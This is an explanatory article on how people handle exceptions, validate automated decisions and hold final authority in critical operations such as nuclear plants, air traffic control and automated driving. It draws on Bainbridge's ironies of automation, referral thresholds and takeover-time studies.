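# Human exception handling, validation and final authority in automated critical operations

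## What people still do in an automated operation

Power stations, airliners, hospitals and benefits offices all automate part of their work, but almost all still keep people on duty. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to carry out. Many such functions are part of critical operations, activities in which a wrong or late decision can kill or injure people, stop an essential service or deprive people of their rights. The people who remain in these operations usually have one or more of three jobs: they handle cases the automation cannot, check its decisions, and have final authority.

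### Three jobs in one control room

An operator in the control room of a nuclear power plant may handle exceptions, validate the automation's output and hold final authority. An alarm system monitors the plant's measurements. A computer-based procedure system reads plant data, works through the logic of each step and recommends a course of action. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes this equipment for the safety reviewers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

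When a plant enters a state that fits no procedure, the operator has to work out for herself what is wrong. Such a state is an exception, a case outside what the designers built, tested or permitted the automation to decide. Validation means judging the machine's decision against evidence or standards that do not come from the machine alone, as when the operator compares a step recommended by the procedure system with an instrument that the system does not read. Final authority is the power to decide what the plant does next if she disagrees with the recommendation.

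An operator can handle exceptions without holding final authority. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives the example of a process plant in which normal running and shut-down are automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions are manual. The operator takes over in the situations the automation cannot manage, but the automatic shut-down does not require her consent. O'Hara and colleagues accept such arrangements. They hold that personnel should generally be in charge of the automation, able to redirect it, stop it and assume control, but they allow for automatic actions such as a scram, the emergency shut-down of a reactor, because people cannot reliably perform some actions in the time available.

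Validation can also be a person's only role. Bainbridge describes a monitor who checks that the automatic equipment is working correctly and calls a supervisor if it is not, leaving someone else to take over and decide. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives a similar example from public administration. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

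People can also have final authority without handling exceptions or validating output. Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. As far as the anecdote shows, the managers ran and checked nothing, but their presence kept the automation on. In a weaker form of this split, people have authority on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS paper, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

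The EDPS defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Because one term covers all three jobs, an organisation can easily believe it has staffed all of them when it has staffed only one. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says that as long as people are responsible for a task, they must have the authority to exercise that responsibility and the means to intervene.

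### Supervisory control

Engineers call the control room operator's kind of work supervisory control, a term the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to shape. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) describes it as a situation in which a person, aided by a computer, interprets what is happening and gives the computer subgoals, which it then tries to achieve automatically.

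Two loops run at once. In the inner loop, a computer repeatedly measures the process, compares the measurement with the target and adjusts the equipment. In the outer loop, a person looks at the results and changes the targets. Sheridan often splits the computer too, into one part that communicates with the person in terms she understands and one or more others that act on the process, sometimes at a distance and with a delay. The operator therefore sees the plant through at least one computer that interprets it for her.

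He lists six things the supervisor does: she plans, teaches the computer by giving it commands, monitors its execution, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes in an emergency or to reprogram it, and learns from experience. A later version of the list, on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) page, includes diagnosis as a separate item. According to the same page, the list does not make it easy to see the person's proper role in each context.

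Sheridan's six functions cover the three jobs unevenly. Intervention covers exceptions and monitoring covers a good part of validation, but none of the six covers settling a disagreement. The scheme assumes that the human gives the orders, which leaves little room for the question of who prevails. That question does arise in a plant with an automatic scram or a job centre with nervous managers.

### Approving, monitoring and setting the rules

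Supervisory arrangements differ in how closely a person is involved in each decision, and most of all in what happens when that person does nothing. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it takes place. A person *on the loop* monitors the automation and can intervene, but actions go ahead unless she does. Someone who only sets the rules decides in advance and may not be monitoring when the automation applies them.

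O’Hara and colleagues turn this into five levels for nuclear plants:

- In manual operation, people do everything.
- In shared operation, the automation performs some parts of a task and the operators the rest.
- In operation by consent, the automation acts when operators direct it to, and they monitor closely and approve its actions.
- In operation by exception, the automation performs all tasks until it meets specified circumstances, in which operators must approve the critical decisions.
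- In autonomous operation, the operators monitor and provide backup "if necessary, feasible, and permitted".

Operation by consent puts the operator in the loop, because the system needs her approval to act. In operation by exception, she is mostly on the loop, supervising the system, and steps in only for decisions marked as critical in advance. This approach depends on the right decisions having been marked. At the top level of automation, an operator who cannot feasibly act as backup can only watch.

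Researchers often use a finer, ten-point scale. In the version that the 2023 review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies to farm robots, level 1 leaves a function wholly to the person and level 10 wholly to the robot. At level 4, the robot proposes a decision, but the person can choose another. At level 6, the robot gives the person a limited time to veto its decision before carrying it out. If that time is too short for the person to understand the case, level 6 is the same in practice as level 10.

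The EDPS points out that a process with a human in the loop is still in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

The rule-setter has more time than the others. An engineer who sets the pressure at which a reactor trips can spend weeks choosing it, and Bainbridge observes at the end of her paper that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the engineer cannot see the particular case, and her mistake recurs in every case the rule covers. The EDPS treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, since a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect. In its later checklist, EDPS (2026), it asks for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements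 where the automation is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Most critical operations need both rule-setters and people on shift.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single level of automation for a whole plant leaves out a lot of detail, because designers can automate the parts of a decision separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have a high or low level of automation, regardless of the others. O’Hara and colleagues use a similar division for nuclear plants, and their examples fit the four stages well.

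| Stage | What the plant automates | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An alarm system detects abnormal readings | Looks for what the alarms have missed |
| Analysing it | A support system assesses the plant's condition or finds the cause of a fault | Judges whether the diagnosis fits |
| Choosing | A procedure system recommends a course of action | Accepts, changes or rejects it |
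| Acting | Software issues the control commands in sequence | Starts the sequence and follows its progress |

A plant might automate the first stage almost completely, give the operator a list of possible causes at the second, leave the choice to her at the third, and have the machine carry out the fourth once she has agreed. For a scram, the same plant automates every stage. The level of automation can also change during a shift. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerised procedure that normally runs a set sequence of steps and then stops for the operator, but she can switch it to a mode where she controls each transition.

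The early stages deserve more attention than they usually get, since a person can only choose from what reaches her. *Algorithms in the court*, a 2023 survey study of automated judging, sets out levels of automation for each stage. At the low end for acquisition, the computer gathers and displays information and offers to filter it. At full automation, it gathers, filters and prioritises the data without displaying any. A judge or an operator could then still formally make the choice but have no independent evidence to validate anything against.

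The model began in engineering but is now used far outside it. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review from May 2026, uses it to sort AI tools that help hospitals check patients' medicines. Gathering the medication history counts as acquisition, finding discrepancies as analysis, and resolving them as choice. The model works well for describing who does what, but whether it predicts how people will perform is much less certain. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in such systems, and that their predictions frustratingly fail to match real-life observations.

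### Bainbridge's argument

None of these schemes covers how to decide which functions a person should perform. The older approach was to compare people with machines and give each the functions it does best. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, trace this approach to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who proposed it in 1951. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that designers did not assign functions this way in practice.

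Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Strauch recalls in a 2017 tribute of the same title that investigators found operator errors among the causes, and that managers, designers and regulators then called for removing operators from such systems. Bainbridge set out to show why removing them would not work. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

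Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that a designer may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These are an "arbitrary collection" rather than tasks chosen because people do them well, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. In practice, the operator monitors the automation and, when it goes wrong, either calls someone more experienced or takes over.

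Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant smoothly to a new output level with as few control actions as possible, while inexperienced operators made the output swing around the target. Experienced operators who have spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. When the output swings, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last action. Their knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often and develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

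The operator also needs a current picture of the plant, part of what researchers now call situation awareness. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. Something is probably wrong when she takes over, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

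Bainbridge argues that monitoring is harder than it looks, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An operator can call a supervisor when something goes wrong, but the supervisor will be out of practice too.

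Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when asked to validate an automatic controller's decisions. The plant uses the controller because it does the job better than the operator. If rules can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster than the operator can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so she cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why her judgement should count when the two differ.

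Her remedies are more modest than her diagnosis. She recommends that plants shut down automatically where this is simple and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a good controller can mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Operators should control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator, although simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

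Hollnagel and Dekker add that some of the tasks that automation leaves to people appear on no designer's list, a point the 1983 paper only touches on. They cite a study of operating rooms in which anaesthetic teams had to relabel, zero and rearrange a new patient monitor before every heart operation to make it usable. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. On this view, many designs work only because people can improvise, and a count of unautomated tasks will understate what the organisation would lose without those people.

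Bainbridge argues from several empirical premises about operators. Their skill fades with disuse, their attention to a quiet display lapses after half an hour, and they need time to build up a picture of the plant. The sizes of these effects may differ between a reactor and a cockpit. Her premise that designers leave operators an arbitrary and poorly supported set of tasks is also empirical, but it concerns design practice, and she offers little data for it. Her premise that people must do whatever the machine does not is close to a truism, so long as the work has to be done.

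The argument that the operator has an impossible task holds only when rules fully specify the decision and human judgement is inadequate in that setting. An automated controller can outperform the operator on average and still be wrong when she has information it lacks, such as a technician's phone call reporting a stuck valve. She can catch that error without being the better controller, provided she gets the call and has enough time to act on it.

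## How a system recognises a case it cannot handle

A person can handle an exception only if the case reaches them. Sometimes a colleague reports the problem, such as a technician who phones about a stuck valve. More often, the automated system has to refer the case to a person instead of deciding it. The system recognises these cases using much the same sensors and data that it uses to make decisions, so a fault that causes a bad decision can also keep it from referring the case.

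### Where the automation should work

Designers start by writing down the conditions under which they intend a system to work, called its operational design domain. The term comes from road vehicles. SAE, an engineering standards body, defines the domain as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including limits on weather, place and time of day, and features that the road or traffic must or must not have. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) extends this definition to vehicles that people drive or assist remotely. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar definition for any AI-based system.

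Christensen and colleagues divide a domain into a set of parameters with permitted ranges, such as a car's speed, and the relations between those parameters, such as how the tightest possible turn depends on speed. Experts can often state the ranges, but the relations are much harder to write down in advance, especially when they depend on something as complicated as weather. A system that checks only the ranges can therefore accept a speed, a curve and an amount of rain that are each within range but together would send the car off the road.

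An ISO standard cited by Brettin and colleagues requires a vehicle at the border of its domain to begin a safe stop or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. To do either, the vehicle must first detect the border, and Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) warn in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that this can be difficult. They call the validation of such domains an open research question and suggest, among other measures, designing for a margin beyond the conditions the system is expected to encounter in service.

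### Foreseen, hidden and unforeseen exceptions

Exceptions differ in whether the designers foresaw them and in whether the system can detect them when they occur.

A traffic light without power is easy to detect, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had planned for it. It programmed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally to ask a remote employee for confirmation. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports Waymo's account that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but that many requests for confirmation came at once, the answers were delayed, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The plan was inadequate for an outage this large, when the limit becomes the number of vehicles each operator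 can support.

Car designers know that roads flood, but a flooded road is hard to detect because a camera registers the surface of the water and not its depth. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, and it suspended some services while its engineers worked on the problem. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that the company also paused motorway rides to improve how its software handled construction zones.

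Unforeseen exceptions are cases that nobody prepared the system for. In August 2023, a valid flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control. The system had handled more than 15 million plans without encountering that combination of features, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). Systems encounter more of these cases as they run more often and in more places. As Waymo extends its service to 15 US cities, its vehicles keep encountering situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

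Engineers can add an unforeseen case to the list of known cases once it has happened, provided they hear about it. UN News (2026) reports that the UN's new global regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance after sale and to fit them with equipment that records safety data.

### Rules, monitors and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The simplest trigger for a referral is an explicit rule that the system must stop or call a person if a stated condition holds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) contains such rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must go straight to a safe stop if the system recognises misuse or damage. If the car only seems to have left its domain, for example because its positioning was briefly inaccurate, it may carry on once it has confirmed its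 location. These rules are easy to inspect and test, but they catch only conditions that somebody anticipated and a sensor detects, so a car with undetected damage will keep going.

An operating-conditions monitor continuously checks whether a system is still within the conditions it was designed for. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for the obstacle detector in a valet-parking system. They started with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and worked back through its possible causes to conditions a car can measure: light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, visibility in metres and speed in kilometres per hour. A Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities, uses these readings and the detector's own uncertainty to estimate how likely the detector is to work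 correctly. It also gives a variance for that estimate.

An algorithm also adjusted the limits using simulated drives, with some odd results. Under one of the learned rules, for the same fog and sun angle, the car is inside its domain with vehicle lighting of up to about 60 lux but outside it when the lighting is brighter. This may reflect a real weakness, such as glare, or an accident of the simulated data. An engineer would have to find out which before relying on the rule.

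Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not need a written list of hazards. They measure how far a new case lies from cases on record. Christensen and colleagues treat each recorded operating condition as a point surrounded by a bell-shaped zone of similarity, which scores 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. If a new condition scores *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on against the recorded points, its overall score is

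1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.4 against two recorded points give an overall score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside the domain if its overall score reaches a threshold. The designers set this threshold using further recorded conditions and the share of good cases they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they have examples from outside the domain, the algorithm shrinks the nearby zones until all those examples fall below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a real aviation problem.

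They chose a fixed formula over a neural network because a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs would itself need training, safety assurance and, on their approach, its own operational design domain. The formula avoids this problem, but it compares cases only along the dimensions that somebody chose to record. It could therefore miss an unfamiliar element in the flight plan of an aircraft flying at an ordinary height and speed in ordinary weather.

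### When a referral is worth its cost

Many systems also refer cases to a person when their confidence is low. A classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category, usually outputs a probability for each possible category. If the most likely category has a probability of 93%, the estimated chance of error is 7%. The system can refer every case in which this estimate exceeds a threshold.

The rule for choosing that threshold goes back to Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose that the machine errs on a case with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*. A referral costs *R*, which covers her time and the delay, and an error costs *E* whoever makes it. Leaving the case to the machine has an expected cost of *mE*. Referring it has an expected cost of *R* + *hE*. Referral is cheaper when *mE* > *R* + *hE*, and dividing by *E* gives

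*m* > *R*/*E* + *h*.

With a referral cost of 5, an error cost of 100 and a human error rate of 2%, the threshold for referral is 5/100 + 0.02, or 7%. If an error cost 1,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. It can never fall below the person's own error rate, however low the referral cost, because sending her cases that the machine is more likely to get right than she is adds errors. The calculation should use her error rate on the cases she receives, which may well be higher than her average because people and machines often find the same cases hard.

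In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 cases, the machine errs on 1% of 9,000 cases and 20% of the other 1,000. If it handles them all, it makes 90 + 200 = 290 errors. With the 7% threshold, it sends the 1,000 hard cases to a person, who makes 20 errors, so the total falls to 90 + 20 = 110.

Now suppose 100 of the 9,000 easy-looking cases are novel. The machine's estimated error probability for these is also 1%, but its actual error rate is 60%. Under the same policy, the machine makes 89 errors on the 8,900 ordinary cases and 60 on the novel ones. The person still makes 20, so the total is 169.

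| Policy | Errors if stated probabilities are right | Cost | Errors with 100 novel cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 290 | 29,000 | 349 | 34,900 |
| Refer the 1,000 hard cases | 110 | 16,000 | 169 | 21,900 |
| Refer everything | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 70,000 |

No threshold on stated confidence can separate the 100 novel cases from the 8,900 ordinary ones with the same score. A threshold below 1% refers all 9,000 to a person, and any higher threshold leaves them all with the machine.

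A detector of unfamiliar inputs could separate novel cases from ordinary ones, and it would not have to be very accurate to be worth using. If the person errs on 2% of novel cases too, which is a generous assumption, referring one costs 7 on average and leaving it to the machine costs 60, so each catch saves 53. Each ordinary case referred by mistake costs an extra 6. A detector that caught all 100 novel cases would still lower the total cost if it also flagged almost a tenth of the ordinary ones.

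Stated probabilities can also contain smaller errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each category of case and reports a better balance. Separate thresholds help if the machine is consistently overconfident about one category, but they would not help with the novel cases in the batch, which look like any other case in their category.

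### Conformal prediction

A newer way to set the threshold, conformal prediction, does not take the machine's probabilities at face value. It uses cases with known answers to find out how large the machine's mistakes usually are. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, turn it into a trigger for referral. For a fraud detector, the steps are these:

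1. Set aside transactions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each transaction as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate, say 10%, and find the score that about 90% of these transactions do not exceed.
4. For a new transaction, work out the score that each possible answer would have, and keep every answer at or below that limit.
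5. If exactly one answer remains, let the machine decide. If both "fraud" and "not fraud" remain, or neither does, refer the transaction to a person.

The set of remaining answers contains the correct one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces more sets with two answers and therefore more referrals.

But 90% is an average over all cases, and coverage of a rare category can be much lower. If 10 of 1,000 test transactions are fraudulent, the method can miss all 10 and still stay well within the 100 or so misses it is allowed. Singh and colleagues ran 3,150 experiments on 15 public datasets, on subjects including card fraud, medical diagnosis and truck failures. In the worst cases, the standard method's sets contained the correct answer for under 1% of the rare category. A variant that calculates a separate limit for each category raised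 that coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. However, it also keeps "fraud" on the list for more innocent transactions, so a person may have to review more of them.

Singh and colleagues then compare total costs, including a cost for each review and, in one version, allowing for reviewers' mistakes. Their policy cost less overall than ordinary confidence thresholds under review budgets they consider realistic. They also derive the highest cost per review at which referral is still worthwhile on a given dataset. That formula assumes reviewers never make mistakes, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of referral.

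The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the test cases. An empty set may be a sign that they do not, so the policy is right to refer the case to a person. But the 100 novel cases in the invented batch would probably not be referred, because the machine gives its answer 99% on each of them, which leaves a single answer in the set.

### Deferring to a particular person

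Chow's rule in the form above uses a single human error rate, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. A reviewer might be excellent on chest X-rays and mediocre on wrists. It would then make sense to send her a fairly easy chest image and leave a harder wrist image to the machine. Researchers call a method that learns to assign cases this way "learning to defer". In "learning to reject", the system declines to decide a case without estimating how well the next decision-maker will do.

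In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state that a system should ideally defer when the machine's expected loss on a case exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. This is Chow's rule with *h* free to vary from case to case. The hard part is estimating the difference in expected loss. Some methods train the machine and the deferral rule together, but Soen and colleagues train only the deferral rule, which takes much less computation when the model is large. Their method defers a case if it fits the kinds of case the expert handles well better than the kinds the machine handles well. One version gives extra weight to uncertainty that the expert is likely to resolve, since there is little point in deferring a blurred image that the expert cannot read either.

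In experiments, the method was competitive with the usual alternatives and held up better across datasets corrupted in different ways. It also kept its performance without retraining when the share of cases to defer changed, which is useful where the number of staff varies. According to the paper, simple rules based on the machine's confidence can fail when experts specialise or when the cases change over time.

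When several experts are available, the system must decide whether to defer and to whom. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats this as a single choice among the machine's possible answers and the experts. The system incurs a penalty if it answers wrongly or, if it defers, a penalty set for the chosen expert, which can vary by case.

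All this requires records of how each expert decided past cases, and a small office may not have many. Soen and colleagues also model the expert as a fixed function from cases to answers, which could equally be a larger computer model. A human reviewer at the end of a long queue is unlikely to be that consistent.

### When nobody can help in time

A referral takes time and sometimes nobody answers, so the system needs a minimal risk condition, a stable state to enter when it cannot continue. For a road vehicle, SAE defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The right way to stop depends on the fault and the place. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, for example, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might halt at once. UN guidance that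 GlobalAutoRegs summarises also allows a vehicle to stop in its lane, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because a fault can prevent it from reaching the best one. For example, a car with a steering fault may not be able to reach the hard shoulder. The two simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

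Simply stopping can be dangerous. In 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in Wuhan after what police called a system malfunction. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries. A stopped car can also become unable to drive away. SlashGear reports that about a dozen Waymo vehicles stuck in the crowds after San Francisco's fireworks in July 2026 stood still for so long that some ran out of battery power.

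Brettin and colleagues describe a danger of using remote operators as the backup. Suppose a car reaches a construction site outside its domain and an operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and its own software was not designed to drive there. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers varied how hard a disconnected car braked in a straight line on an urban road and how quickly the following driver reacted. They concluded that this kind of stop could be unsafe under their assumptions.

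They propose letting a remote operator take a vehicle only to places where it could still stop adequately by itself. This test is stricter than requiring good mobile reception, and better, because no network can guarantee an unbroken connection. But it would also rule out some of the places where remote help would be most useful.

SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on the UN rules, says that automated driving features must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their domain. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a companion proposal on reporting, notes that the rules do not define "unsafe location" or require a report when a vehicle completes its stop in one. Regulators may therefore not learn of such stops.

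### The flight plan that stopped the system

In the UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023, a system detected an exception and stopped safely, but people were still unable to deal with it. NATS, the company that runs UK en-route air traffic control, uses the FPRSA-R system to extract the UK part of each flight plan for its controllers. That morning the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The plan complied with international rules, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had added waypoints to it as usual before sending it on.

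According to the independent review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, FPRSA-R found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. It rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched the two, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The system correctly treated this as impossible, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode so that no corrupt data would reach a controller.

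The backup took over at once and received the same plan. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the same error occurred and it shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults.

The remaining option was to enter plans by hand. FPRSA-R handled 700 to 800 plans an hour in a typical busy period, while staff at the centre in Swanwick could enter about 60, using seven terminals that they normally used to correct the few plans the system rejected. The controllers' system held four hours of flight data, which became less accurate as flights changed speed, route or height. NATS therefore limited traffic, first to 360 flights an hour and by 13:00 to 30 an hour. The panel found no safety incidents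 caused by the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

Engineers took more than four hours to find the flight plan that had shut the system down. According to NATS's own investigation, the system's log recorded the shutdown but did not identify the plan that caused it. The software removed a message from its queue only after processing it, so the plan stayed at the front and shut the system down again each time the engineers reconnected it. The manufacturer knew how the queue worked and isolated the message about 20 minutes after NATS called.

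NATS regards the case as practically unforeseeable because the fault required six features in a single flight plan. But its own design document described how to handle duplicate waypoints, and the manufacturer missed that logic when writing the code. The panel had expected the manufacturer and NATS to test whether the code followed the specification. The panel has the better argument, because nobody would have needed to predict the Los Angeles flight to test that one requirement.

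The panel, NATS and the manufacturer also disagreed about whether the software should have stopped everything. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The manufacturer said that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same plan. The panel still thought that the design should have isolated the plan. With hindsight, the manufacturer agreed that the backup should not have received the data that had just shut down the primary system.

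NATS estimated that matching 80% of the system's capacity by hand in the busiest seven months would require about 200 extra people, cost £10.75 million a year and lead to more errors. The panel accepted that this was not worthwhile. If the software had set the faulty plan aside, the staff at the seven terminals would probably have had one more plan to enter by hand.

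## Taking over control at short notice

In a takeover, a person assumes direct control of a process that automation was running. Whether she can do this safely depends on how much time she needs and how much she has before the hazard. When the UK's flight plan system failed, controllers still had four hours of flight data and could reduce traffic while engineers looked for the fault. The driver of an automated car approaching roadworks may have ten seconds to take over.

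### The steps of a takeover

A driver who takes over has to notice the alert, understand the situation, choose what to do, act, and see whether the action worked. Researchers usually time only part of this. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles and define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. That input is generally a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. The clock therefore stops when she begins to act. The rest of the manoeuvre has to fit into what they call the takeover buffer:

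time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) requests a takeover 7 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, a lead time used in many experiments. The obstacle is 210 metres away, and braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres, so the driver must start braking within (210 − 75)/30 = 4.5 seconds. If she starts braking after 2.7 seconds, she stops 54 metres short of the obstacle, but if she starts after 5 seconds, she hits it at about 48 km/h.

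### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took a mean of 2.72 seconds to take over control, although the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the mean was only 1.14 seconds. The shorter time may be due as much to the drivers as to the setting, since a manufacturer's test drivers expect to take over.

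Takeover times typically have a long tail on the slow side, so an average does not show how long the slowest drivers take. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes simulator trials with 97 UK drivers at University College London and Loughborough University. The simulated car drove itself for two to four minutes while drivers read, ate, used a phone or did nothing, and then prompted them to take over. The researchers told drivers to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe, but did not mention that the rules for automated lane-keeping systems allow 10 seconds.

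| Activity | Mean takeover time, UCL | Fully stopped the activity, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped the activity, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 88.1% | 3.87 s | 87.5% |
| "Eating popcorn" (cotton balls) | 4.02 s | 81.4% | 4.59 s | 79.2% |
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 4.28 s | 15.5% | 4.57 s | 43.5% |
| Reading a magazine | 4.33 s | 90.3% | 4.50 s | 95.7% |
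| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 s | 79.7% | 4.67 s | 83.3% |
| Game on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 12.1% | 5.25 s | 82.6% |

The fastest takeover took 0.70 seconds and the slowest 24.40. Some drivers took more than 10 seconds, and the same people tended to be slow whatever they had been doing. A fixed time limit that is long enough for most drivers may therefore be repeatedly too short for the same minority. The trials probably understate the problem, because drivers have little time to become bored or sleepy in a few minutes of automated driving.

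A quick takeover can also be a poor one. Many drivers at UCL started driving with the film still playing or the game still running. Drivers there took control by touching the wheel or a pedal, whereas those at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher handed over control. This may be why far more people at Loughborough put down the handheld phone, although only 24 people took part there and the simulators also differed. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates shorter takeover times with harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes.

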